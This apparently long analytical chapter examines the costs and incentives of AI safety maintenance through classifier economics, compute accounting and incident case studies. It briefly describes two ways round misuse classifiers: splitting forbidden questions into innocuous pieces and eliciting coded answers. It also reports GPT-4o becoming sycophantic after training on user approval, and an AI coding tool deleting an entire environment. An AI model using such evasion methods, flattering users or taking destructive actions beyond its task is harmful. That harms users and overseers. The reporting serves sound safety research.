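### The running cost of misuse classifiers

Some safety costs arise each time a customer uses a model. A misuse classifier is a second, usually smaller model that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones, such as requests for help with biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its own classifiers, reports that they added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to answer queries. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The extra computing costs money, and so do the refusals, since they may annoy customers with harmless questions.

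A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, attacked the older design again in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two ways round it. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in coded language that made no sense without the question. The researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. It seemed harder to fool but needed about 50 per cent more computing, so they looked for ways to reduce that.

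The first saving came from checking conversations in two stages. Suppose a careful classifier costs $3 per thousand conversations and a quick one costs $1. The quick one reads all thousand and passes on the 100 that look suspicious, which the careful one checks for 30 cents. The total is $1.30 instead of $3. Newer models and more efficient software saved a good deal more. The second saving came from replacing the quick classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing because it is a simple calculation on signals that the main model already produces while it writes its answer.

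| Safeguard | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | about 150 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | about 28 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probes | under 4 | fewer than any of the others |

The weaknesses were rare, so the differences in the last column are uncertain. Testers found two in 226,000 attempts on the second system. They would have found about four at the older design's rate, and the difference could be due to chance. But in more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, no one got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

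The safeguard's older design added 23.7 per cent to the cost of a query, while the latest adds just under 1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the main models changed as well. Refusals also fell, to 0.05 per cent of live traffic.

Running a classifier is a regular cost, like the "tax" on AI agents described earlier. Attacking the classifier again and repairing the weaknesses this exposes is safety maintenance, and the developer in this case did it thoroughly. However, the case is a weak test of whether firms skimp on maintenance, because the repair also made the product cheaper to run and reduced the number of customers it turned away. A firm that had to run a classifier would have wanted most of the repair even if it didn't care about safety.

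### Where the upkeep of released models disappears

Most of these figures concern research or tests before release. Anthropic's three measurements cover how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents on its systems, and how the company divides its computing. None of them measures what it spends on re-testing models that customers already use. The 6 per cent includes that work only if Anthropic counts it as safety research rather than as part of serving customers.

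Gan's model has a similar gap. It divides a developer's computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that lowers all later risk, and in the main version of the model this knowledge never depreciates. That may be a fair simplification for scientific discoveries, but it doesn't fit safety test results, which may no longer hold once the model has new memory or tools, or classifiers that attackers have learned to evade.

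Even a complete account of safety computing could hide neglected upkeep, because re-testing uses so little of it. Consider the figures for a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year on research computing, including $60 million on safety. Every month it repeats the safety tests on the ten models it has on sale, at $20,000 in computing per model. This re-testing costs $2.4 million a year, or 0.24 per cent of research computing. If the developer stopped all re-testing, its safety share would fall from 6 to 5.76 per cent, which still rounds to 6.

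The published share of a developer's budget that goes to safety would therefore give a deployer almost no information about the upkeep of the model it bought. The date of that model's last safety test would be more useful and much easier to report.

### Logging computing by purpose

Some people want to make developers account for their computing because they hope to slow AI development. Their proposals could also produce data on maintenance. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

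*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme for reporting how a company uses its chips. The company would log every job, including the chip time used and who started it. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, estimate how much capacity stood idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, chosen at random so that it couldn't pick flattering ones.

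Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with invented figures:

| Use of computing | Share |
|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data then helps train models | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Unlike Anthropic's 6 per cent figure, the table separates classifiers from research, but it has no entry for the upkeep of released models. An auditor could partly fill this gap from the log. Each entry for a model run internally, including for tests, would record which model ran and when, so the auditor could identify tests run after the model went on sale. A label for maintenance would work better, because some of those tests would have other purposes, such as comparing an old model with a new one.

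Companies could also cheat the scheme, for instance by classing capability research as something else. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. That would be accurate enough to tell whether capability research takes 64 per cent of a company's computing or 20 per cent. If the error is a share of all computing, it could be larger than all the computing the company uses for safety.

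These proposals were also not designed to find small jobs. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing as negligible, which makes sense for anyone trying to slow down AI. Most safety maintenance would fall below the threshold, so a company would have to log staff hours as well as chip-hours to measure it.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their computing to safety, and that auditors make them publish the resulting code and findings, with limited exceptions. This would avoid some of the trouble over definitions, because a company that passed off a big capabilities advance as safety work would probably have to share it with its rivals. Publication would also give engineers some public credit for preventing harm. But companies could meet the minimum most easily with large experiments, and a re-test that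 uses $20,000 of computing would barely count towards it.

### Can a small share be enough?

A small share of a very large budget can pay for a lot of safety work. Six per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would have been $300 million. Campaigners often judge safety budgets by their size relative to other spending, and 6 per cent looks like neglect compared with some proposed targets. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of research budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

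More computing may also add little. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety at a 5 per cent share needs no dedicated computing, for example because staff learn it by studying models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share:

learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

In Gan's model, doubling the share of computing spent on safety to 10 per cent raises learning by only about a fifth, but spending more is still worthwhile. In one scenario, customers give up enough computing to raise the safety share to a constant level of nearly 15 per cent. If the company does more of that work early, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk starts lower. Gan took the 75 per cent from an example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the learning formula, so these numbers can't be used to set a real company's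 budget. The model does show that diminishing returns alone don't justify a small safety budget, because the right amount also depends heavily on how much harm is at stake.

The classifiers are better evidence for the objection. Their computing cost fell by more than 95 per cent, yet they seem to protect at least as well as before. Anyone tracking only the spending would have thought Anthropic was abandoning the safeguard.

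For maintenance, the earlier formula for the best interval gives a more general reason. If a company bears all the losses and maintains its system at the best interval, it spends

K/T = √(aK/2)

a month, where K is the cost of one round and a is how much the monthly loss grows each month. With K at $40,000 and a at $5,000, that is $10,000, whether the company earns $100,000 a month or $100 million.

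Now suppose the company gains four times as many users. Errors do four times as much harm, so a rises to $20,000, but one round of tests still costs $40,000. The best monthly spending doubles to $20,000. If revenue has quadrupled, maintenance's share of revenue halves, even though the company is still spending the best amount. A fast-growing developer should therefore expect to spend a smaller share of its revenue on maintenance even as it spends more in total.

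A company that skimps on maintenance can report spending the same share of revenue on it. If the company has gained no users but bears only a quarter of the harm its models' errors do, it spends $5,000 a month on maintenance instead of $10,000, which also halves the share. To tell the two companies apart, an outsider would need to know how often each one tests its released models and how much harm their errors do.

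## Do incident reports trace harm to postponed maintenance?

When an automated system fails badly enough, a regulator may investigate or the company may publish an explanation, and either can reveal postponed work. A developer's budget can't show, for example, whether the developer re-tested last year's model on time.

A case shows that a firm did harm by postponing maintenance to save money only if the firm knew the maintenance was due, put it off because of cost or time, and would have prevented the harm by doing it. A case would meet all of these conditions if, for example, a hospital scheduled an audit of its risk model for October, cancelled it to save €10,000, and then missed patients all winter because of an error the audit would have found.

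The test about prevention is easy to pass in hindsight, because after almost any accident an investigator can find some check that would have caught the fault, including checks nobody had thought of beforehand. So it matters whether the firm knew the work was due. A case that passes every test shows that the firm deferred the work, but not necessarily that it skimped.

### Nine-year-old code at Knight Capital

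The most detailed official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Knight Capital is the trading firm mentioned earlier as an example of the danger of dead code. Its system followed rules written by programmers rather than using AI, but the same kind of leftover code surrounds many AI models.

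Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but chose to leave its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not re-test Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

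In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers. On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started running Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

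Maintenance would almost certainly have prevented the Knight incident. The SEC concluded that double-checking the installation could have averted it, and that a re-test in 2005 could have exposed the fault. If Knight had deleted the code at any time in the nine years it went unused, the switch would have had no old code to activate. It is less clear whether Knight knew the work was due. It planned to delete the code in 2012, but the SEC mentions no earlier deadline, and the firm had no written procedure for testing unused code. The SEC also doesn't explain why Knight left the code in place. Programmers may have wanted to save a few hours, or feared that deleting it would break something else.

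Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, although some other traders got worse prices that morning and some got better ones. The case therefore doesn't fit the theory that firms neglect maintenance because others bear the loss. If a second technician's check had cost $200, it would have been worth paying for even if it had only a one-in-2.3-million chance of preventing the loss. A more likely explanation is that the old code did nothing for nine years, so managers had no reason to think about it.

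Knight also had warnings. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks went on using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. On the morning of the accident, before the market opened, the software sent staff 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read such messages. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013), less than 3 per cent of what the accident had already cost it.

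### Hospitals that kept an old sepsis model

The sepsis model mentioned earlier, which missed two-thirds of cases in an outside test, comes from Epic Systems, a health-record software company. Epic released it in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. University of Michigan researchers published the test in June 2021 and reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and reported an AUC of 0.65.

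The model's poor result three years after release could mean that it had drifted or that it was never good. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed how Epic developed it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. Recalibration can't fix a model that predicts the wrong thing. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, quotes Epic as saying that today's standard definition of sepsis did not exist when the company developed the model.

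There are also some signs of drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news outlet STAT, which found that the model's predictive value had dropped significantly over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) lists a change in the patients during the pandemic as a possible cause. The hospital acted quickly in this case because the fault was making work for its own staff.

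Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it started work on a replacement sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out. The old model used the same fixed weights at every hospital. The new one, released in November 2022 according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, is trained on data from each hospital's own patients.

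The better evidence of delay concerns the hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at nine hospitals in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. With both set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 of every 100 patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 for the old one. If a hospital's rate rose from 10 to 20 per 100, its nurses would check 300 patients instead of 600 to find the same 60 cases.

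Yet in August 2025, nearly three years after the release, Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the old one. Even the four health systems in the study took about nine months to two years to switch. The last was the University of Michigan, which relied on the old version for its alerts until November 2024, although its own researchers had exposed that model's weakness in 2021. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two county emergency departments that were still using the old version in 2023. By two common measures, its alerts were about as accurate as alerts sent at random.

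These hospitals had good reason to know that an upgrade was due, but they put it off, and it is unclear why. Each of the four health systems had to fine-tune the new version on its own past patients, and the score at which it caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so switching takes more work than an ordinary update. Some hospitals may also have been waiting for independent evidence, since the first large multi-site test appeared only in February 2026. That excuse is weaker because the old version had already done badly in independent tests.

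It is also uncertain how much harm the delay did. A hospital that upgraded on the first day would have spared its nurses many false alarms, but nobody knows how many patients it would have saved. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the alerts and did not study whether the new version saves lives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version looks strong when researchers judge it once per patient, with an AUC of 0.86, but weak when they judge every score it produces, with an AUC of 0.62.

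Drift is a more speculative explanation for the losses at Zillow, a US property website that used a model to help set its offers for houses. In November 2021 the company announced that it would stop buying houses, after writing down the value of those it owned by about $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. A model that had fallen behind a fast-moving market could have caused such a loss. But the company was also trying to buy many more houses when prices were hard to forecast, and a freshly retrained model might have lost money too. Zillow said nothing to suggest that it had postponed an audit or a retraining.

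### Old instructions and an old workaround

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. According to xAI, an update that went live on the night of 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours had brought back "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones marked as obsolete. The instructions included a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and a direction to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI then deleted the obsolete code.

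If this account is right, the case resembles Knight's, because someone at xAI knew the instructions were obsolete but left them where an update could reactivate them. xAI did not say why. But Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that, a few days earlier, xAI had told Grok in its current instructions to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That instruction is so close to the old one that it might have produced similar posts even if xAI had already deleted the old code. xAI also had an interest in blaming forgotten code, which is less embarrassing than a recent decision by its managers.

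*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults that made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a feature that Anthropic had not yet launched. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first and 16 per cent at its peak, after engineers changed how they spread the load between machines. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Neither of these two faults seems to have involved overdue work.

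The third bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude's software sometimes dropped the most likely next word and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the program, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed users to a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding, unnoticed, in an approximate calculation Anthropic used because it was fast.

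Anthropic's engineers triggered the deeper fault by removing old code. One could call this deferral, since the fault had stayed in place for eight months behind a temporary repair, but the engineers didn't know it was there. Knight's failure, by contrast, came from keeping old code. An engineer who remembers the Anthropic case may be more reluctant to delete old code, and keeping it can lead to a failure like Knight's.

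Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the decline looked at first like normal variation. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. It then promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Continuous tests might have found the first fault in days, but nothing suggests that anyone had planned them earlier and postponed them.

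### Agents with outdated or missing information

The best-documented case of stale information in 2026 comes from Amazon. In March the Financial Times linked a series of outages at Amazon's online shop to AI tools. Amazon disputed much of the story but confirmed that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, and it blamed this one on user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

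This incident resembles the hypothetical case of the office agent that finds February's spending limit in its notes. The information was wrong because nobody had updated it, and an engineer trusted the advice that the tool based on it. Correcting the page would probably have prevented the mistake. Amazon has not said whether anybody knew the page was out of date or whose job it was to correct it.

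An outdated page doesn't by itself show that Amazon was skimping on maintenance. Suppose a company has 10,000 wiki pages and an employee needs fifteen minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 2,500 hours and cost $250,000 at $100 an hour, and most of the pages would be harmless. While only people read the pages, the company may be right to leave many unchecked, because an experienced engineer often recognises an old one. Once an AI tool draws on all of them and presents the result with equal confidence, the same errors do more harm, and the company should check more often.

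A second case from 2026 involves pruning. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally keeps a record of its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each change. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, reprocessing the whole record was slow and costly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that engineers therefore set the system to clear the old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made the system keep clearing it at every later step. The agent kept working but lost track of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, although the change was meant to save them money.

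Anthropic released the change on 26 March and corrected it on 10 April. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 only on 16 April, so an outside customer could not have used it for this check in March. It is hard to name any overdue maintenance that would have prevented this failure. The pruning itself caused the harm, as it did in some of the experiments described earlier.

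In the same report, Anthropic described two other mistakes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster, which many users disliked, and it had added an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and they withdrew the instruction at once. Running broader tests before release would have helped, and Anthropic has since said it will do so for every such change.

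### An update that pleased too much

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces an April 2025 incident to new changes in training, not to postponed maintenance. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update included several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

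The new version did well on most of OpenAI's usual tests, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Managers released it anyway because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems. OpenAI had not postponed a scheduled sycophancy test, though a critic could say it should have added one sooner. The harm began with the update, and OpenAI ended it by restoring the previous version, a step that can't fix a model that has decayed through neglect.

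### How the cases score

| Case | Known to be due? | Put off? | For cost or time? | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Zillow, 2021 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Doubtful |
| Hospitals that kept Epic's old sepsis model | Probably | Yes | Not stated | Unclear |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably | Probably | Not stated | Possibly |
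| Anthropic's three faults, 2025 | No | Partly, for one fault | Not stated | Possibly, for one fault |
| OpenAI's sycophantic update, 2025 | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Amazon's outdated wiki, 2026 | Not stated | Apparently | Not stated | Probably |
| Claude Code's pruning bug, 2026 | No | No | Does not apply | Does not apply |

All eight cases fail the test for motive, because nobody has published evidence that a manager postponed the work to save money or time. Knight and the hospitals that kept the old sepsis model come closest to passing all four tests.

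Changes started more of these incidents than neglect did. Five of the eight began when a company altered its own software: the Knight, Grok and OpenAI incidents and both of Anthropic's. The billing errors that UW Health caught also followed a change to a form. The Decoder reports that in December 2025 Amazon engineers let an AI coding tool make changes to a system, and the tool deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this account. The sepsis model is the only case where harm plausibly continued for years without anybody changing anything.

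Neglected maintenance and new changes often cause harm together, though. Knight's new code would have been harmless if the firm had deleted the old code first. By xAI's account, the same is true of Grok's update. In cases like these, neglect creates a hazard that can go unnoticed for years until a change triggers it. As with Fowler's messy code, leftover code may never harm a firm that rarely changes its software, but a firm that releases updates every week risks triggering it each time.

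Testing after each change therefore seems to matter most for a system that changes often. Better tests might have prevented several of these failures, while a drift audit every four months would have prevented very few.

### What never becomes an incident

Eight well-known cases can't show how often neglect does harm, because sudden failures are much easier to notice than slow ones. Knight's staff saw the problem as soon as the market opened. xAI saw Grok's posts the next morning, and OpenAI knew within two days of finishing its release that something was wrong. Anthropic needed more than five weeks to find the causes of its faults. Epic's sepsis model was in use for about three years before anyone published an independent test. People took longer to find the slower, less visible declines, and presumably some are never found.

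Suppose one hospital's model stops working for a day and misses five patients, while another's drifts and misses one extra patient a month for a year. The drift causes more than twice as many missed patients as the outage, but it can't be tied to a particular day. A collection of incidents will therefore include only the outage, which has a date and a cause.

Incident databases have the same bias, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and published. Epic's model is on record because a university hospital had data on nearly 30,000 patients and researchers who wanted to examine it. Most hospitals that used the model had no such study. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that the United States has no central reporting requirement for cases where faulty AI leads to poor patient care.

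Companies also write most of the explanations themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal Amazon document about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted those words before managers met to discuss the document. Amazon says the newspaper's account was inaccurate. Both sides argued about whether AI was to blame, and the question of why the wiki was out of date got almost no attention.

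Some companies do publish embarrassing details. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed Anthropic's 2025 report and quoted the company's remark that it doesn't usually share so much about its systems. Anthropic made an exception after customers had complained for weeks. Companies are under less pressure to explain failures that the people harmed can't see, so published reports probably overrepresent faults that annoyed paying users.

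Budget decisions are the hardest thing to find in incident reports. The SEC had the power to investigate Knight and wrote that brokers must invest appropriate resources in their technology, but it gave no figure for what the firm saved by leaving old code in place or doing without a second technician. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Accident investigators connected the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery to a decision to cut costs, but none of the accounts of AI failures here was written by such an investigator. A manager who cancels an audit to save money has no reason to write that down, and an engineer explaining a failure months later may not know that one was planned.

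## What makes firms keep up safety maintenance?

Managers decide whether to pay for an audit by comparing its cost with the visible losses the firm would otherwise bear. A remedy can therefore lower the cost of a round of maintenance (K), raise the firm's share of the harm (s), or make hidden losses visible. Governments can also require the work by law, although both the European Union and US bank supervisors relaxed their rules in 2026.

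### Cheaper maintenance

*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a system that consolidates an agent's memory in nine stages while the agent is idle. It reduces each group of near-identical entries to one version, strengthens facts that have been useful to the agent, lets unused ones fade, and looks for facts that still need verification. For the office agent, this could merge the three notes about PDF invoices without taking up staff time. The system passed more than 2,200 software tests, which check that its parts work as designed but don't measure whether an agent makes fewer mistakes in a real company.

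AI agents could also do much of an audit. Every night, an agent could repeat the safety tests on a hospital's AI system using 2,000 invented patients, compare its answers with the previous version's, and send a nurse only the ones that had changed. The nurse could review 30 changed answers in an afternoon.

Suppose automation of this kind cuts the power company's K from $40,000 to $10,000. If the company bears a quarter of the loss, it now chooses an interval of

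T = √(2 × 10,000 / (¼ × 5,000)) = 4 months

instead of eight. Four months used to be the best interval for everyone. But now that maintenance is cheaper, the best interval has fallen to two months, so the company still waits twice as long as it should.

| Change | Interval the company chooses | Maintenance per month | Average loss to everyone per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
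| Company bears all the loss | 4 months | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| K falls to $10,000 | 4 months | $2,500 | $10,000 | $12,500 |
| Both | 2 months | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Cheaper maintenance reduces the harm by the same amount as making the company pay for all of it, and requires no lawsuit or inspector. But the table doesn't include the price of the automation software. The software saves the company $5,000 a month and saves everyone combined, including the company, $12,500. If it costs $8,000 a month, the company won't buy it, even though the total savings exceed the price. A developer that can spread the same $8,000 over 100 customers has a much better reason to pay for it.

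Hospitals' experience so far gives little sign that K is falling. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer has found the upkeep of clinical AI far more expensive than expected. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a July meeting that included hospital executives. One executive's hospital group had installed software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Each tool needed training for doctors and new compliance arrangements, and the business case had included none of these costs. A hospital that leaves out such costs can end up with a model that it can't afford to maintain and perhaps shouldn't have bought.

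### Checking the automated checks

An automated audit can miss problems too, as UW Health found with its AI coder and Anthropic with its older code-reviewing model.

Suppose the power company's $10,000 audit can't detect a fifth of the problems caused by drift. The monthly loss from those problems grows by $1,000 each month, reaching $12,000 after a year, however often the company runs the cheaper audit. The company would still need the old $40,000 audit to find them. If it bore all the losses, it should run one about every nine months, since √(80,000/1,000) is 8.9. Automation would replace more than half of the expensive audits, but a manager who saw a clean automated report every few weeks might easily cancel the rest.

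If consolidation is cheap, a firm may also do too much of it. Letting unused entries fade is sensible for old invoices, but dangerous for a rule the agent needs once a year, such as what to do when a supplier reports a stolen bank account. ElephantBroker reduces this danger with separate checks that apply fixed safety rules, but only for rules that somebody has written down. The experiments on repeated rewriting described earlier are a good reason to keep the old notes and test the new ones before an agent relies on them. K includes the cost of those tests, even if the consolidation itself costs almost nothing.

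### Liability and insurance

A firm that has to compensate the people it harms bears more of the loss, but only for the harm they trace to it. Suppose courts always award full compensation, but only one in ten injured patients connects the injury with a badly calibrated model. The firm then pays for a tenth of the harm. With K at $40,000, it waits about 12.6 months between rounds instead of four.

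Liability can even discourage audits. If a hospital audits its model and finds an error, an injured patient's lawyer can use the audit record against it, whereas without an audit the hospital can say it didn't know. This is the strategic ignorance that Owens and colleagues described. Courts could remove the advantage of not auditing by counting a missing audit as evidence of negligence.

How a court divides damages also matters, because splitting every claim equally between a developer and a hospital would weaken the incentive for both. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, took a different approach in a brief published in November 2026. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the association assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations, and argues that each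 should be accountable for its own part. For example, a hospital might have a month to send the developer data on patient outcomes, and the developer another month to recalibrate the system. If patients were harmed because the hospital never sent the data, the hospital would pay all the damages.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken these incentives, depending on its terms. A policy that covers every claim at a fixed price leaves the firm with almost none of the loss. If the insurer charges more when an audit is overdue, the firm pays for the risk before anyone is hurt, as careless Texas oil drillers did.

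Insurers may not yet cover enough of the risk to push firms to maintain their AI systems. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The percentage makes the growth look more dramatic than it is, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A gap in coverage gives a large company a stronger reason to maintain its AI, because it has to pay claims itself. If an uninsured start-up has few assets, people it injures may get nothing, and no insurer is asking when it last tested its model.

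### What hospitals want from vendors

Contracts can deal with harm that never reaches a court. At the Los Angeles meeting, Jennifer McCaney, the chief innovation officer of UCLA Health, said that AI features now appear in ordinary finance and personnel software and change on the vendor's schedule. No hospital group can monitor all of them, so she expects hospitals to choose vendors partly by how well the vendors monitor their own products. In October, *‘AI is a living organism’* (Dyrda, 2026) reported on vendors' accountability after launch, with the chief medical information officers of Endeavor Health and a Johns Hopkins doctors' group.

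A vendor will want payment for this work. Suppose a vendor has a model with the same K and a as the power company's, bears a quarter of the loss, and currently does maintenance every eight months. Moving to four months would raise its own costs from $10,000 to $12,500 a month, but it would reduce everyone else's losses by $7,500 a month, three times the vendor's added cost. Ten hospitals could cover that added cost by each paying an extra $250 a month. They will offer this only if they receive enough of the $7,500 benefit, and much of it may go to patients who have no part in the negotiations.

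Hospitals also need contract terms specific enough to enforce. A contract could require the vendor to report every month the number of patients who deteriorated divided by the number the model predicted, and to repeat an agreed set of tests within 30 days of every update. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) covers the whole life of a product for US healthcare organisations, including legal protections in the contract, monitoring and withdrawal from use. But the DiMe Society, a digital medicine group, observes that most contracts for healthcare AI are still bespoke. A vendor with 200 customers may therefore face 200 different reporting requirements, which raises K for no benefit. Standard terms would be cheaper, and a small hospital could use them without hiring a specialist lawyer.

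### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, to monitor it after sale. The Act's original *Chapter IX* defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to identify any need for corrective action. Under the amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 72*, a company still needs a written monitoring plan and must check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also monitor how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could reveal problems like the feedback loops that Sculley and colleagues described.

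The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, give companies longer to prepare. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the duties for listed high-risk uses will begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI covered by existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. In 2025 it proposed dropping the standard plan to give companies more flexibility, according to the Council of the EU's summary. The final version requires only guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

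A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules unless the company substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. This exemption could discourage maintenance. Suppose an old model needs a $40,000 overhaul that would bring it under rules costing $200,000 to comply with. The repair would then cost $240,000 in total, so the company may leave the model alone. A simple recalibration probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but a company that isn't sure may avoid that too.

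The Act as passed in 2024 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking a provider's main duties. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. If a firm saves €40,000 by skipping an audit, a €15 million fine would deter it even if regulators caught only one offender in 375. For a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, the limit is €600,000, so regulators would have to catch one in 15 to deter it. Real fines may be much lower than the maximum. The duties have not begun, so nobody yet knows whether Article 72 will change what companies do.

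### US banks before and after 2026

As early as 2011, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve advised banks to review every model at least once a year and keep comparing its forecasts with what happened. If staff often overrode a model, the bank should treat this as a possible sign that the model needed revision. The people checking a model should generally have no stake in the result and enough authority to challenge its developers. The supervisors also suggested tying these reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. This is a sensible answer to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom identified, provided someone can judge that quality.

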